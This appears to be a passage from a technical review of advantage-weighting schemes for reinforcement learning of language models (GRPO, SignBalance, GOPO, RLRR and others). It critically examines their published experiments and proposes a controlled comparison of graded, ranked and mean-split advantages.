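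## Unequal sets and the balance between reinforcement and penalty

Centred and standardized advantages always sum to zero within a group, but mean-split labels sum to zero only when the two sets are the same size. Skewed rewards can make the sets very unequal. For example, the group with a −3.0 outlier has seven labels of +1 and one of −1, for a total of +6.

Pass/fail rewards are the cleanest place to study this imbalance, since splitting them at the mean discards no reward information.

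### Weights under pass/fail rewards

Suppose that a share p of the rollouts in a group pass. The mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A pass lies 1 − p above the mean and a failure lies p below it, so standardization gives

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Mroueh, who derived these weights for GRPO, points out that they adapt to the model's success rate. When passes are rare, each pass gets a large positive weight and each failure gets a small negative one. When the model usually passes, each failure gets a large negative weight.

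| Passes out of 16 | GRPO weight of a pass | GRPO weight of a failure | Sum of plain signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | −14 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −8 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +8 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +14 |

When one of 16 samples passes, GRPO gives it a weight of 3.87, which exactly offsets the 15 small negative weights on the failures. Using only the signs gives the pass +1 and each failure −1, so the penalties have 15 times the total weight of the reinforcement.

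### What a net negative weight does

Each label is the sum of the group's average label and a deviation from that average. With one pass in 16, the average label is −0.875, the pass deviates by +1.875, and each failure deviates by −0.125. The deviations sum to zero and are proportional to the centred advantages. The average label pushes down every sampled response, including the pass.

Averaged over many rollouts, this common push cancels, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Decugis and colleagues show that with pass/fail rewards, any weights computed only from the group's rewards give an expected update along the gradient of the pass rate, so an imbalance changes the length of that expected update but not its direction.

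The imbalance adds noise, as with the uncentred threshold labels earlier. Subtracting the average label lowers the mean square of the weights from 1 to 4p(1 − p), so unbalanced labels are 4p(1 − p) times as efficient as balanced ones. At a pass rate of 1 in 16, this relative efficiency is 0.23, so unbalanced labels need about 4.3 times as many rollouts.

In any single update, the common push moves probability away from the responses that the model happened to sample and toward those it did not. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, derive the size of this effect for a simplified model in which every possible response b has its own logit, the raw score that a softmax converts into a probability:

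$$\Delta h_b = \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[b \text{ sampled}]\,A_b - C\,\pi_b\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate, C is the sum of the group's advantages and π_b is the response's current probability. For an unsampled response, only the second term remains. If C is zero, the update does not change the response's logit, and if C is positive, it lowers the logit. If C is −14, the logit rises by 14ηπ_b, even though the group contains no information about whether the response is good.

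A real model chooses individual tokens rather than whole responses, and its optimizer changes the effect. Under plain gradient descent, the push on an unlikely token is tiny because it is proportional to the token's probability. Adam rescales each parameter's step. In a simplified version of Adam that Decugis and colleagues analyse, every token absent from the batch moves by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of the total advantage. A negative total raises all the unlikely tokens together. In their runs with unbalanced weights, the main pattern of change in the model's output layer had the same sign for more than 99.9% of the vocabulary, including Chinese, Russian and Thai text unrelated to the coding problems in training. The effect was weaker in a 32-billion-parameter model than in a 7-billion-parameter one.

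Plain signs have a negative total on hard prompts, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, and a positive total on easy prompts, which makes them less probable. Decugis and colleagues predict that weights of this kind will amplify a collapse in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

Giving penalties more weight than reinforcement can help. Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with eight rollouts per problem and either multiplied or divided the positive advantages by ten. Multiplying them made entropy fall fastest, and on two of three test sets this version solved fewer problems than the others when it had more than 16 attempts at each. Dividing them made the penalties dominant and gave better results than GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, this version matched the untrained model, while GRPO did worse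 than the untrained model on two test sets. But the dominant penalties could also destabilize training in its later stages.

Decugis and colleagues tried a milder version that doubled the negative weights. Single-attempt accuracy was 35.7% on a coding test, compared with 37.4% for balanced weights, and 43.1% on a mathematics competition, compared with 37.9%. Neither difference is much larger than the reported standard deviations. They recommend starting with balanced weights and adding a bias toward penalties only if entropy collapses.

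In both experiments, the researchers chose the bias and applied the same factor to every prompt. With a mean split, the bias depends on how each group's rewards are distributed, and a single outlier can determine its direction.

Balance matters more when the rollouts come from an older version of the model, as they often do when generation and training run in parallel. The gradients then no longer average to zero, so adding a constant to every weight changes the expected update. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that a baseline can guarantee stable training here only by removing the negative weights, which also stops the model from learning from failures. *ASymPO* (2026) describes the zero sum of group-relative advantages as a stabilizing signal and attributes instability when training on older rollouts to positive and negative contributions that no longer cancel.

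### Averaging within each set

Dividing each label by the size of its set restores the balance. If n₊ rollouts lie above the mean and n₋ lie below it, each rollout above gets a weight of 1/n₊ and each rollout below gets −1/n₋. With one pass in 16, the weights are +1 and −1/15. In the group with the −3.0 outlier, they are +1/7 and −1. The update is the average gradient of the rollouts above the mean minus the average gradient of those below it.

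Wu and colleagues showed, with their contrastive form of GRPO, that it already works this way when rewards are pass/fail. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, show that the factor multiplying the difference of averages is the standard deviation of the rewards. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds the same difference of averages in RLOO, which differs from GRPO only in how much weight each prompt gets. Subtracting the average label from every label also gives the same direction. Once a group is reduced to two sets with equal weights inside each, balance fixes the direction of its update, and the developer can choose only how much weight the group gets.

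The MPO loss needs no correction for unequal sets, because its softmax balances them. With seven responses in the better set and one in the worse set, the weights at the first step are +1/56 for each better response and −1/8 for the worse one, so they add up to zero over the eight responses. This balance does not restore the reward differences that the split removed.

### Lucky guesses and SignBalance

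*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) objects to the large weight that GRPO gives to rare passes. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random should pass about four times in 16. A group of 16 with only one pass has done worse than that, yet GRPO gives the pass an advantage of +3.87, the same as it would give a rare pass reached by sound reasoning.

Their argument splits the pass rate into two parts:

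$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g$$

where p_r is the chance of reaching the answer by reasoning and p_g the chance of getting it some other way. If a model reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of four options at random, it passes 32.5% of the time, and less than a third of its passes come from reasoning.

SignBalance gives every passing rollout a weight of +1, regardless of how many others pass, and every failing rollout a weight of −n₊/n₋. The total weights of the passes and failures are therefore equal in magnitude.

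| Passes out of 16 | SignBalance weight of a pass | SignBalance weight of a failure | Total on each side, SignBalance | Total on each side, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −0.07 | 1 | 3.87 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 | +1 | −15 | 15 | 3.87 |

These weights equal the centred advantages divided by the group's failure rate. SignBalance therefore pushes the model in the same direction as GRPO on any one prompt and changes only how much the prompt counts. A group with 15 passes gets 15 times the weight of a group with one pass, while GRPO gives the two groups equal weight. Decugis and colleagues list the same weights as "binary contrastive" and derive the objective that these weights maximize, −log(1 − p), which favours prompts that the model already solves. SignBalance cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a rare correct solution, so it reduces the influence of both when it gives hard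 prompts less weight.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on about 7,500 problems from the MATH competition set, with 16 rollouts per problem. They tested it on eight benchmarks, four of which have small sets of possible answers. SAT-Math and AQuA are multiple-choice, while MATH-500 has open answers. The table compares SignBalance with three alternatives, including one that gives every pass +2.5 and every failure −1.

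| Weights | Average of eight tests | MATH-500 | SAT-Math | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.24 | 56.6 | 65.6 | 29.5 |
| Signs alone | 35.09 | 51.8 | 71.9 | 29.9 |
| Fixed +2.5 and −1 | 35.05 | 53.4 | 71.9 | 31.9 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 35.4 |

Balancing the signs raised the average by 1.52 points, more than the 0.85 gained by moving from GRPO to plain signs. Both sign methods did worse than GRPO on MATH-500, where guessing rarely works and a rare pass is more likely to reflect real reasoning.

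These differences are weak evidence. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and they picked each run's best checkpoint by its average on the same eight tests they report. The scores on SAT-Math and on AMC, a competition test, are consistent with sets of 64 and 83 questions. If those sizes are right, SignBalance beat GRPO by four questions on each test, and those eight questions account for more than half of its lead in the average. SignBalance stayed ahead on three of the tests with small answer sets through most of training, so one lucky checkpoint does not explain its lead, but one lucky run still could.

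Another variant in the ablation standardizes passes and failures separately. With pass/fail rewards, the printed formula gives every rollout an advantage of zero, because all the rewards within each class are equal. The variant nevertheless scored 34.39, slightly above GRPO, so the code must have differed from the formula.

The lucky-guess explanation also fits the experiment poorly. Wang and colleagues used the multiple-choice questions only for testing, so GRPO could not have rewarded lucky guesses on them. They argue that the training problems can be guessed too, because 56% of them have short answers from a limited range. But by their own figures, a random guess of the right type would be correct on only about 1.5% of the training problems. They also write that choosing at random among the ten most common answers would score 20.6%, but the most common answer, 2, is correct for only 2.69%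 of problems. The 20.6% must be the share of problems that have one of those ten answers, so a random choice among the ten would score about 2%.

SignBalance also did better in larger models, though its lead in mathematics was smaller. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a harder set of tests, it averaged 43.78, compared with 42.80 for GRPO. This time it also beat GRPO on MATH-500, by 64.8 to 64.0. A 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with SignBalance averaged 37.80 on six question-answering tests, compared with 36.00 for Search-R1, but about 70% of that gain came from one test. Wang and colleagues compared SignBalance with plain signs only on the smallest model, so the benefit of balancing the sets is untested in larger models.

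### Groups in which every rollout agrees

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, studied how often a group contributes nothing because all its rollouts pass or all fail, and what this costs. For a prompt with pass rate p, the chance of such a group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If every prompt had a pass rate of 25%, all the answers would agree in 32% of groups of four. Many real prompts have pass rates near 0 or 1, which makes agreement more common. In one run with Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, 55% of the groups contained only failures and 14% only passes, so 69% contributed nothing.

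Their remedy, the Sign advantage, sets the advantage to 2r − 1, so a pass always gets +1 and a failure always gets −1. The table compares it with standardized advantages. The untrained model scored 25.5%.

| Advantage | Rollouts per prompt | Runs | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized | 4 | 7 | 28.4% | 26.5–30.6% |
| 2r − 1 | 4 | 7 | 73.8% | 64.6–90.1% |
| Standardized | 8 | 7 | 81.7% | 80.9–82.2% |
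| 2r − 1 | 8 | 5 | 85.8% | 82.6–93.6% |

Despite its name, the Sign advantage splits rewards at a fixed one half, not at the group mean. It equals 2(r − ½), which gives an ordinary policy gradient with that baseline and every weight doubled. Its labels match those of a mean split in groups with both passes and failures, but when every rollout fails, it gives each one −1, while a mean split gives zero. A mean split would therefore have learned nothing from the same groups as the standardized advantages, so the gain is not evidence for splitting at the mean.

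Another method in the same experiment supports Nie and colleagues' explanation. TASA averages within each set, and when all four rollouts agree, it gives each one +¼ or −¼. In mixed groups of four, its weights differ from the standardized ones by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.7. TASA reached 45.9%, compared with 28.4% for standardized advantages, so most of the difference probably comes from the groups in which all rollouts agree.

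Penalizing a group whose rollouts all failed can be useful because lowering the probability of failures, averaged over many such groups, raises the probability of a pass. Nie and colleagues prove that the expected update from these groups increases the chance that at least one of G rollouts passes.

But centred advantages do not lose this signal on average. Their expected update is (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the pass rate at every level of difficulty, because the weights in mixed groups compensate for the zeros in groups whose responses all pass or all fail. A baseline of one half is also noisier on hard prompts. At a pass rate of p = 5%, its efficiency relative to a baseline at the true pass rate is 4p(1 − p) = 0.19. The signal-to-noise analysis therefore doesn't predict a gain of 45 points.

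The models received little training, which may be part of the explanation. Each run had 200 steps with four groups per step. If 69% of groups are uniform, all four will be uniform in about 23% of steps, and standardized advantages provide no signal in those steps.

The starting accuracy of 25.5% also seems to understate what the model could do. It was measured with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. When Nie and colleagues sampled answers to 200 questions, with up to 512 tokens each, the untrained model was correct 81.4% of the time. The model trained with standardized advantages scored 85.3% and the one trained with 2r − 1 scored 93.2%, so the gap between them shrank from 45 points to 8. Much of the original gap may therefore reflect cut-off answers or a missing answer marker. Penalizing groups that contain only failures could correct such faults quickly without teaching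 the model much arithmetic.

With eight rollouts, standardized advantages closed most of the gap with 2r − 1, trailing by 4.1 points. Those runs also limited answers to 192 tokens instead of 256, so the results for four and eight rollouts aren't strictly comparable. On MATH-500 with eight rollouts, standardized advantages scored higher instead, averaging 32.3%, while 2r − 1 averaged 29.3% over three runs (43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%). A smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, gained nothing from 2r − 1 on GSM8K.

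Other methods recover some of the wasted groups without a fixed baseline. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until it has mixed groups, and *NGRPO* (2025) gives every rollout in a failed group the same negative advantage. Graded rewards make wasted groups less common, since eight failed programs rarely earn exactly the same partial credit.

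## Experiments comparing binary, ranked and graded advantages

Gupta and colleagues' comparison of MPO and W-MPO is the closest published work to a direct test of the mean split. W-MPO differs mainly by also weighting each response by its distance from the mean reward. If the split discards useful information, W-MPO should perform better because its weights restore some of it.

The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard also uses a judge but has harder prompts. Each cell gives the MPO score and then the W-MPO score, in percent.

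| Starting model | Training responses | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | Model's own | 28.2 → 29.5 | 29.4 → 30.6 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | Model's own | 49.0 → 52.1 | 50.6 → 52.5 | – |
| Mistral-7B, base | Fixed dataset | 18.4 → 20.3 | 14.4 → 14.9 | 13.2 → 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | Fixed dataset | 18.4 → 20.1 | 15.1 → 15.6 | 18.4 → 18.5 |

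The weights raised every AlpacaEval 2 win rate, but most of the gains were small. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, not counting variation between training runs. With the fixed dataset, the plain win rate rose by only 0.5 points, so much of the length-controlled gain may come from shorter answers. The Arena-Hard score fell slightly for one model and barely changed for the other.

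The first two rows may also compare different sets of responses. Their MPO scores come from the version that trained on the top two and bottom two of five responses, whereas W-MPO is defined as splitting all the responses at their mean. If it did so here, it also trained on the middle response. The fixed-dataset rows are a better test, since the paper describes splitting at the mean when scores are available. But if the experiments used W-MPO's printed code at the recommended settings, the weights were almost equal in all four rows and can't explain the gains.

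The threshold and the loss also affected results in the same experiments. The best-versus-rest baseline, MPO-1vsk, had length-controlled win rates of 15.2 for Mistral and 17.3 for Llama on the fixed dataset, 3.2 and 1.1 points below MPO. Moving the threshold changed the scores about as much as adding the weights did. InfoNCA, which trains the model to match a probability distribution computed from the reward scores, reached only 14.8 and 15.9. It uses the sizes of the rewards but still did worse than MPO's two unweighted sets, so a graded loss is not automatically better than a binary one.

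### ReNCE and its margin

Zhang and Stratos compared ReNCE with several other methods by training Qwen3-4B with each and evaluating it on six mathematics tests. ReNCE averaged 63.0%, DAPO 61.8%, GRPO 60.3% and a version of DPO that uses fresh rollouts 57.8%. Qwen3-4B averaged 46.4% before this training.

ReNCE's lead over DAPO comes entirely from two small tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Each has 30 problems, and every model attempted each problem four times, for a total of 240 attempts per model. ReNCE got 14 more of these right than DAPO did. On the other four tests, DAPO averaged 71.4% and ReNCE 70.3%.

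The methods also had different training schedules. GRPO trained for 200 rounds of sampling with 4 updates per round, DAPO for 80 rounds with 16 updates, and ReNCE for 50 rounds with 16 updates. ReNCE also filtered prompts more strictly. Zhang and Stratos tested both methods with both filters:

| Prompts kept for training | DAPO | ReNCE |
|---|---|---|
| Any with mixed results | 61.8 | 58.9 |
| At most half positives | 61.5 | 63.0 |

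With DAPO's usual filter, ReNCE improved at first and then diverged, ending 2.9 points behind. The choice of filter thus mattered more than the difference between the two methods.

ReNCE's margin pushes worse negatives down harder, so ablating it comes closer to testing the effect of graded information. Removing the margin lowered the average from 63.0% to 62.9%, and replacing it with a constant lowered it to 61.2%. Zhang and Stratos kept the margin because it made scores vary less between checkpoints.

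This result is weak evidence about the effect of grading, because ReNCE's rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 were almost binary. In a group with a correct answer, every negative had a margin of 0.9 or 1, so there was little gradation to remove.

The constant margin's score is more useful as a measure of noise. If the constant applied only to negatives, it would nearly match the ordinary margin in any group with a correct answer. If it applied to every rollout, it would cancel in the softmax and match the version with no margin. One of those versions scored 63.0% and the other 62.9%, so the constant margin's 61.2% is surprising. Groups without a correct answer could explain some of the gap, since a constant applied only to negatives would be ten times the ordinary margin there. The rest is probably chance. The full gap of up to 1.8 points is larger than ReNCE's lead over DAPO.

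Zhang and Stratos also compared different forms of the loss, using the same positives and negatives and no margin. ReNCE's loss, which compares each positive with all the negatives, averaged 62.9%. A softmax that also included the other positives averaged 60.6%, and a loss that compared positives and negatives in pairs averaged 60.2%. All three used binary labels, so researchers who change both the loss and the labels in one experiment could easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

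### The missing comparison in DGPO

DGPO weights each image by the size of its advantage. On GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the right arrangement, it scored 0.97, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO and 0.63 for the original model. It also trained about 20 to 30 times faster than Flow-GRPO. But Flow-GRPO generates images by a different procedure and trains on every step of that procedure, so these results don't isolate the effect of weighting images by advantage size.

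*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* reports four ablations, covering a limit on which noise levels the model trains on, the sampling procedure, training on a fixed set of images, and replacing DGPO with Diffusion DPO. DGPO outperformed Diffusion DPO, which the paper attributes to DGPO's use of fine-grained rewards. But Diffusion DPO learns from pairs, so it also lacks DGPO's comparison of whole groups.

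None of the ablations gives the images in each set equal weights. Dividing each label by the size of its set would do this, removing the reward differences within each set while keeping the total weights of the two sets equal, as DGPO requires. Training this version alongside DGPO would show whether the advantage weights matter.

### GOPO

Ranked advantages discard only the sizes of the gaps between rewards, so comparing them with graded ones shows how much the gaps alone contribute.

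Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, made this comparison in February 2026. They argue that reward models learn which of two responses is better, so the order of their scores is more reliable than the distances between them. GOPO replaces GRPO's standardized advantages with

$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

where ρ_i is the rollout's rank, with 1 for the best. In a group of eight, the advantages are 2.00, 1.43, 0.86 and 0.29, followed by the same values with a minus sign. These are twice the ranked advantages given earlier for the group of eight.

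Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on summarization and general chat, using eight rollouts per prompt and rewards from a reward model. They had GPT-5 compare responses from the GOPO and GRPO models after the same number of training steps. GPT-5 picked a winner on each of five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the majority decided the comparison. The table shows GOPO's win rate at the last checkpoint, averaged over three sampling temperatures.

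| Model | Summarization | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 57% |

GOPO's average win rate is 54%, and the preference for it is slight but fairly consistent. The difference in training speed was larger. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. At that point, its responses were about as good as those of the fully trained GRPO model, with win rates of 50% to 53%. GOPO also reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows precise instructions.

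Some of this speed probably comes from the size of the advantages. Choi and colleagues calculate that their mean square is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is 1.71 for a group of eight. Standardized advantages have a mean square of 1, so GOPO's are about 31% larger in root-mean-square size (the square root of the mean square).

An optimizer such as Adam cancels most of the effect of a larger gradient, but GOPO's loss also includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Under Adam, increasing the advantages by 31% and leaving the penalty unchanged has the same effect as weakening the penalty by about a quarter. Choi and colleagues connect the larger updates to the model's faster drift. They stopped training the larger models when GOPO reached a chosen amount of drift, and compared GRPO at the same step, when it had probably drifted less. A comparison at equal drift would show whether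 ranking does more than speed up training.

### RLRR

*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He et al., 2026) introduces RLRR, which avoids most of this problem. For tasks without a checker, RLRR replaces the scores in a group with evenly spaced values from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst, then computes advantages from those values as GRPO does. Because RLRR standardizes after ranking, its advantages have the same root-mean-square size as GRPO's.

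Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with each of two existing reward models, once using the raw scores and once using ranks computed from those scores. They evaluated the results on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks scored by a critic model. Ranking raised the WritingBench score from 72.88 to 73.64 with the first reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with the second. Scores improved in all six subject areas with both reward models, by 0.13 to 1.83 points.

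This is better evidence about ranks than GOPO's win rates are, because each pair of runs shares a reward model and a normalization. But the gains are small, and the scores have no error bars. The paper's best score on this benchmark, 81.33, used a new reward model trained to rank several responses together, so it reflects the change of reward model as well as the use of ranks.

For mathematics, RLRR ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. It then orders the correct answers by length and by a reward model's preference, and the incorrect ones by that preference alone. In the main experiments, this raised the average score on eight mathematics tests from GRPO's 53.4% to 55.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 62.9% to 65.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains seem to show that ranking answers within each side of a binary split is useful.

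A control experiment weakens that conclusion. Niu and colleagues kept correct answers above incorrect ones but randomized the order within each class. On a smaller set of four tests, GRPO averaged 36.3%, the random order 37.5% and the ranking model 38.0%. The random order therefore achieved about 70% of the ranking model's gain over GRPO without any information about quality within the classes.

A clipping rule in RLRR may explain why random ranks helped. The rule stops correct answers from getting advantages below −0.001 and incorrect ones from getting advantages above 0.001. When all eight answers are correct, the top-ranked ones get positive advantages and the rest get advantages near zero; when all eight are wrong, the lowest-ranked ones get negative advantages. If the control kept this rule, even random ranks would have reinforced correct answers and penalized wrong ones in groups where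 GRPO provides no learning signal.

The results for different group sizes fit this explanation. The gain over GRPO was 0.4 points with 4 rollouts and 1.0 with 8, but with 16 rollouts both methods averaged 55.4%. Larger groups more often contain both correct and incorrect answers, which leaves fewer wasted groups to recover.

### A later test of GOPO with the same rewards

Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, later compared GOPO with GRPO using two kinds of reward, a pass/fail check of the final answer and a process reward model that scores the steps of a solution on a continuous scale. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight rollouts per problem and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics tests.

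| Reward | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Pass/fail check | 37.4% | 36.0% |

With the learned scores, GOPO did better on six of the seven tests but scored four points lower on MATH-500. With pass/fail rewards, it did worse on average. This pattern is plausible, but each figure comes from one training run, so differences of about a point could be chance.

Ties could explain the second result. GOPO's formula gives every rollout a different rank, but all passing rollouts have the same reward. If four of eight rollouts pass and the algorithm breaks ties at random, a passing rollout can get any of the four positive advantages, from 0.29 to 2.00. By the signal-to-noise formula, this lowers the efficiency to 0.76. With only one pass in eight, the efficiency is 0.33, because the seven failures get very different advantages even though their rewards are equal.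 Giving tied rollouts their average rank removes this noise and makes the ranked advantages proportional to centred ones.

G3PO sorts rollouts by correctness and then by the process reward model's score, gives tied rollouts their average rank, and assigns GOPO's evenly spaced advantages. It averaged 42.1%, compared with 37.4% for GRPO with the pass/fail check alone. GRPO trained on weighted sums of the two rewards averaged between 36.0% and 39.5%, depending on the weights.

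G3PO's gain of 4.7 points is larger than RLRR's gains over GRPO on mathematics. But G3PO also learns from groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, because the process reward model still ranks them. Pronesti and colleagues did not include a control with random order, so the size of each effect is unclear.

The other comparisons between GOPO and GRPO gave the two methods different rewards. On open-ended medical questions graded with rubrics, GOPO scored 19.1% and GRPO 45.4%, but only GRPO had trained with a correctness check. The result shows that the process reward model was a poor main reward for that task, not that ranks are worse.

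Pronesti and colleagues also measured gradient size in their mathematics runs. The typical gradient was slightly larger under G3PO than under GRPO, but G3PO's gradients never exceeded twice their median. GRPO's gradients exceeded twice their median on 7% of steps and peaked at almost five times the median. Ranked advantages can't exceed 2, which limits such spikes. Mean-split labels have a similar limit, but GRPO can give a lone correct answer in a group of eight an advantage of about 2.5.

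These experiments suggest that the sizes of the gaps between a reward model's scores add little information beyond the scores' order. That agrees with the earlier calculation, which gave ranked advantages an efficiency of about 0.95 with normally distributed rewards. A loss of 5% would be too small to detect in any of these experiments. None of the three papers tests splitting the same scores at the mean, so they don't measure the larger loss from that split.

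### An earlier comparison of binary and exponential weights

Before these methods existed, researchers compared binary and graded weights in offline reinforcement learning, where a system such as a simulated robot learns from a fixed record of past actions. *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones. A critic estimates each action's value, and the advantage is that value minus the average value of several actions sampled from the current policy.

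The method has two main kinds of weight:

$$f = \mathbb{1}[A > 0] \qquad\text{or}\qquad f = e^{A/\beta}$$

The binary weight imitates every action with a positive advantage equally and ignores the rest, which is close to using only the upper side of a mean split. The exponential weight keeps the differences between actions, and β determines how strongly. The paper tested both, along with a second binary version, as variants of one algorithm, so the rest of the loss stayed fixed, unlike in a comparison of ReNCE with GRPO.

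The result of such a comparison still depends on β. If the group of eight consisted of recorded actions, the exponential weight for the 0.90 action would be 1.4 times that for the 0.55 action at β = 1 and 33 times at β = 0.1. Training at β = 1 would be close to plain imitation, while at β = 0.1 almost all the weight would go to the best action. A binary weight could do better than one of these settings and worse than the other.

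*Critic Regularized Regression* also gives an example with two options in which weights computed from individual returns favour the worse option at every setting of β, while an accurate critic would favour the better one. Keeping the sizes of rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that training favours the better option if the weights are a nonlinear function of noisy rewards.

Later researchers have often preferred the exponential version. *Integrating Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers for Sequential Recommendation* (2023) uses it because it is softer and smoother, a design reason rather than a measured improvement. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) shows that other design choices can easily hide the effect of the weights. In its tuned version of the algorithm, removing a second critic lowered performance by 20.8%, and removing layer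 normalization, which rescales values inside the network, lowered it by 16.5%.

### How to run a clean test

A controlled comparison would change only how finely the advantages distinguish between rollouts. The experiments above also changed other things, and the table lists the main ones.

| Confound | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | GOPO's advantages are 31% larger than GRPO's | Match root-mean-square size |
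| Threshold | MPO does better than best-versus-rest | Cut every group at its mean |
| Form of the loss | ReNCE's score depends on its softmax | Use one policy-gradient loss |
| Few training runs | ReNCE's constant margin scored unexpectedly low | Repeat each run with several random seeds |
| Nearly binary rewards | ReNCE's rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0 | Use rewards with many reliable levels |

Experiments with pass/fail rewards can't show whether losing finer reward differences matters, because such rewards have none to lose. This excludes Wang and colleagues' test of plain signs and Nie and colleagues' test of a fixed baseline of one half. Niu and colleagues also tried a baseline of one half with GRPO and found that accuracy fell late in training, so the benefit of that baseline is uncertain.

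Two other experiments used finer rewards but did not test splitting rewards at the group mean. The TailRL localization task compared full scores with fixed thresholds, and the work on discretized reward models used clusters of similar scores for training.

A direct test needs at least four sets of advantages, which the table shows for the group of eight. The last column contains the graded advantages, shuffled at random among rollouts on the same side of the mean.

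| Reward | Graded | Ranked | Mean split | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +1.72 | +1.53 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| 0.62 | +0.44 | +1.09 | +1.00 | +1.72 |
| 0.58 | +0.25 | +0.65 | +1.00 | +0.11 |
| 0.55 | +0.11 | +0.22 | +1.00 | +0.44 |
| 0.52 | −0.02 | −0.22 | −1.00 | −0.21 |
| 0.50 | −0.11 | −0.65 | −1.00 | −2.18 |
| 0.48 | −0.21 | −1.09 | −1.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.05 | −2.18 | −1.53 | −1.00 | −0.11 |
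| Efficiency | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Every column sums to zero and has a root mean square of 1. When the split is uneven, the algorithm has to subtract the average label and rescale to keep this true. Unlike the shuffled and mean-split versions, ranking can change the sign of a rollout's advantage if its reward is near the mean and the mean and median differ.

The shuffled version serves the same purpose as Niu and colleagues' random order. It has the same mix of large and small weights as the graded version, but on each side of the group mean the weights are unrelated to rollout quality. If it trained as well as the graded version, the benefit of grading could not come from information about which rollouts are better.

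Researchers can first apply all four schemes to the same stored rollouts and measure the signal-to-noise ratio of each update. This tests the predicted efficiencies directly, without training. Rollouts can't stay identical during training because the models diverge after the first update, but the runs can share a starting model, prompt order, loss function and number of rollouts.

Matching the size of the weights within each group, as in the table, tests only the effect of grading within groups. Centred advantages also give more weight to groups with a wide spread of rewards, and splitting at the mean removes that difference. A second comparison could preserve the differences between groups by matching the sizes only over the whole batch. In both comparisons, each scheme should have its own tuned learning rate, because a noisier update may need a smaller step. Researchers should also compare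 the models at equal drift from the starting model as well as after equal numbers of steps.

If final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a true difference of one point with 80% power takes about 17 runs per scheme, and detecting a difference of two points takes about 6. Most of the comparisons above found differences of this size using only one run of each method.

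The rewards should include an accurate graded score, such as the overlap between two bounding boxes, and the scores of a reward model. Adding known errors to the accurate score would show when splitting rewards at the group mean helps more by limiting the effect of large errors than it hurts by discarding detail. The comparison should then use the accurate score without the added errors, since a model can raise a flawed reward without improving.

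Varying the group size would help show whether binarizing rewards only makes training less efficient or also changes which responses the model learns to favor. With normally distributed rewards, splitting 25 rollouts at their mean should give about the same precision as graded advantages with 16. If the two versions then trained equally well, the only drawback of binarizing would be the extra rollouts. If the binary version still did worse, even with much larger groups, the labels would be pushing the model toward different responses.
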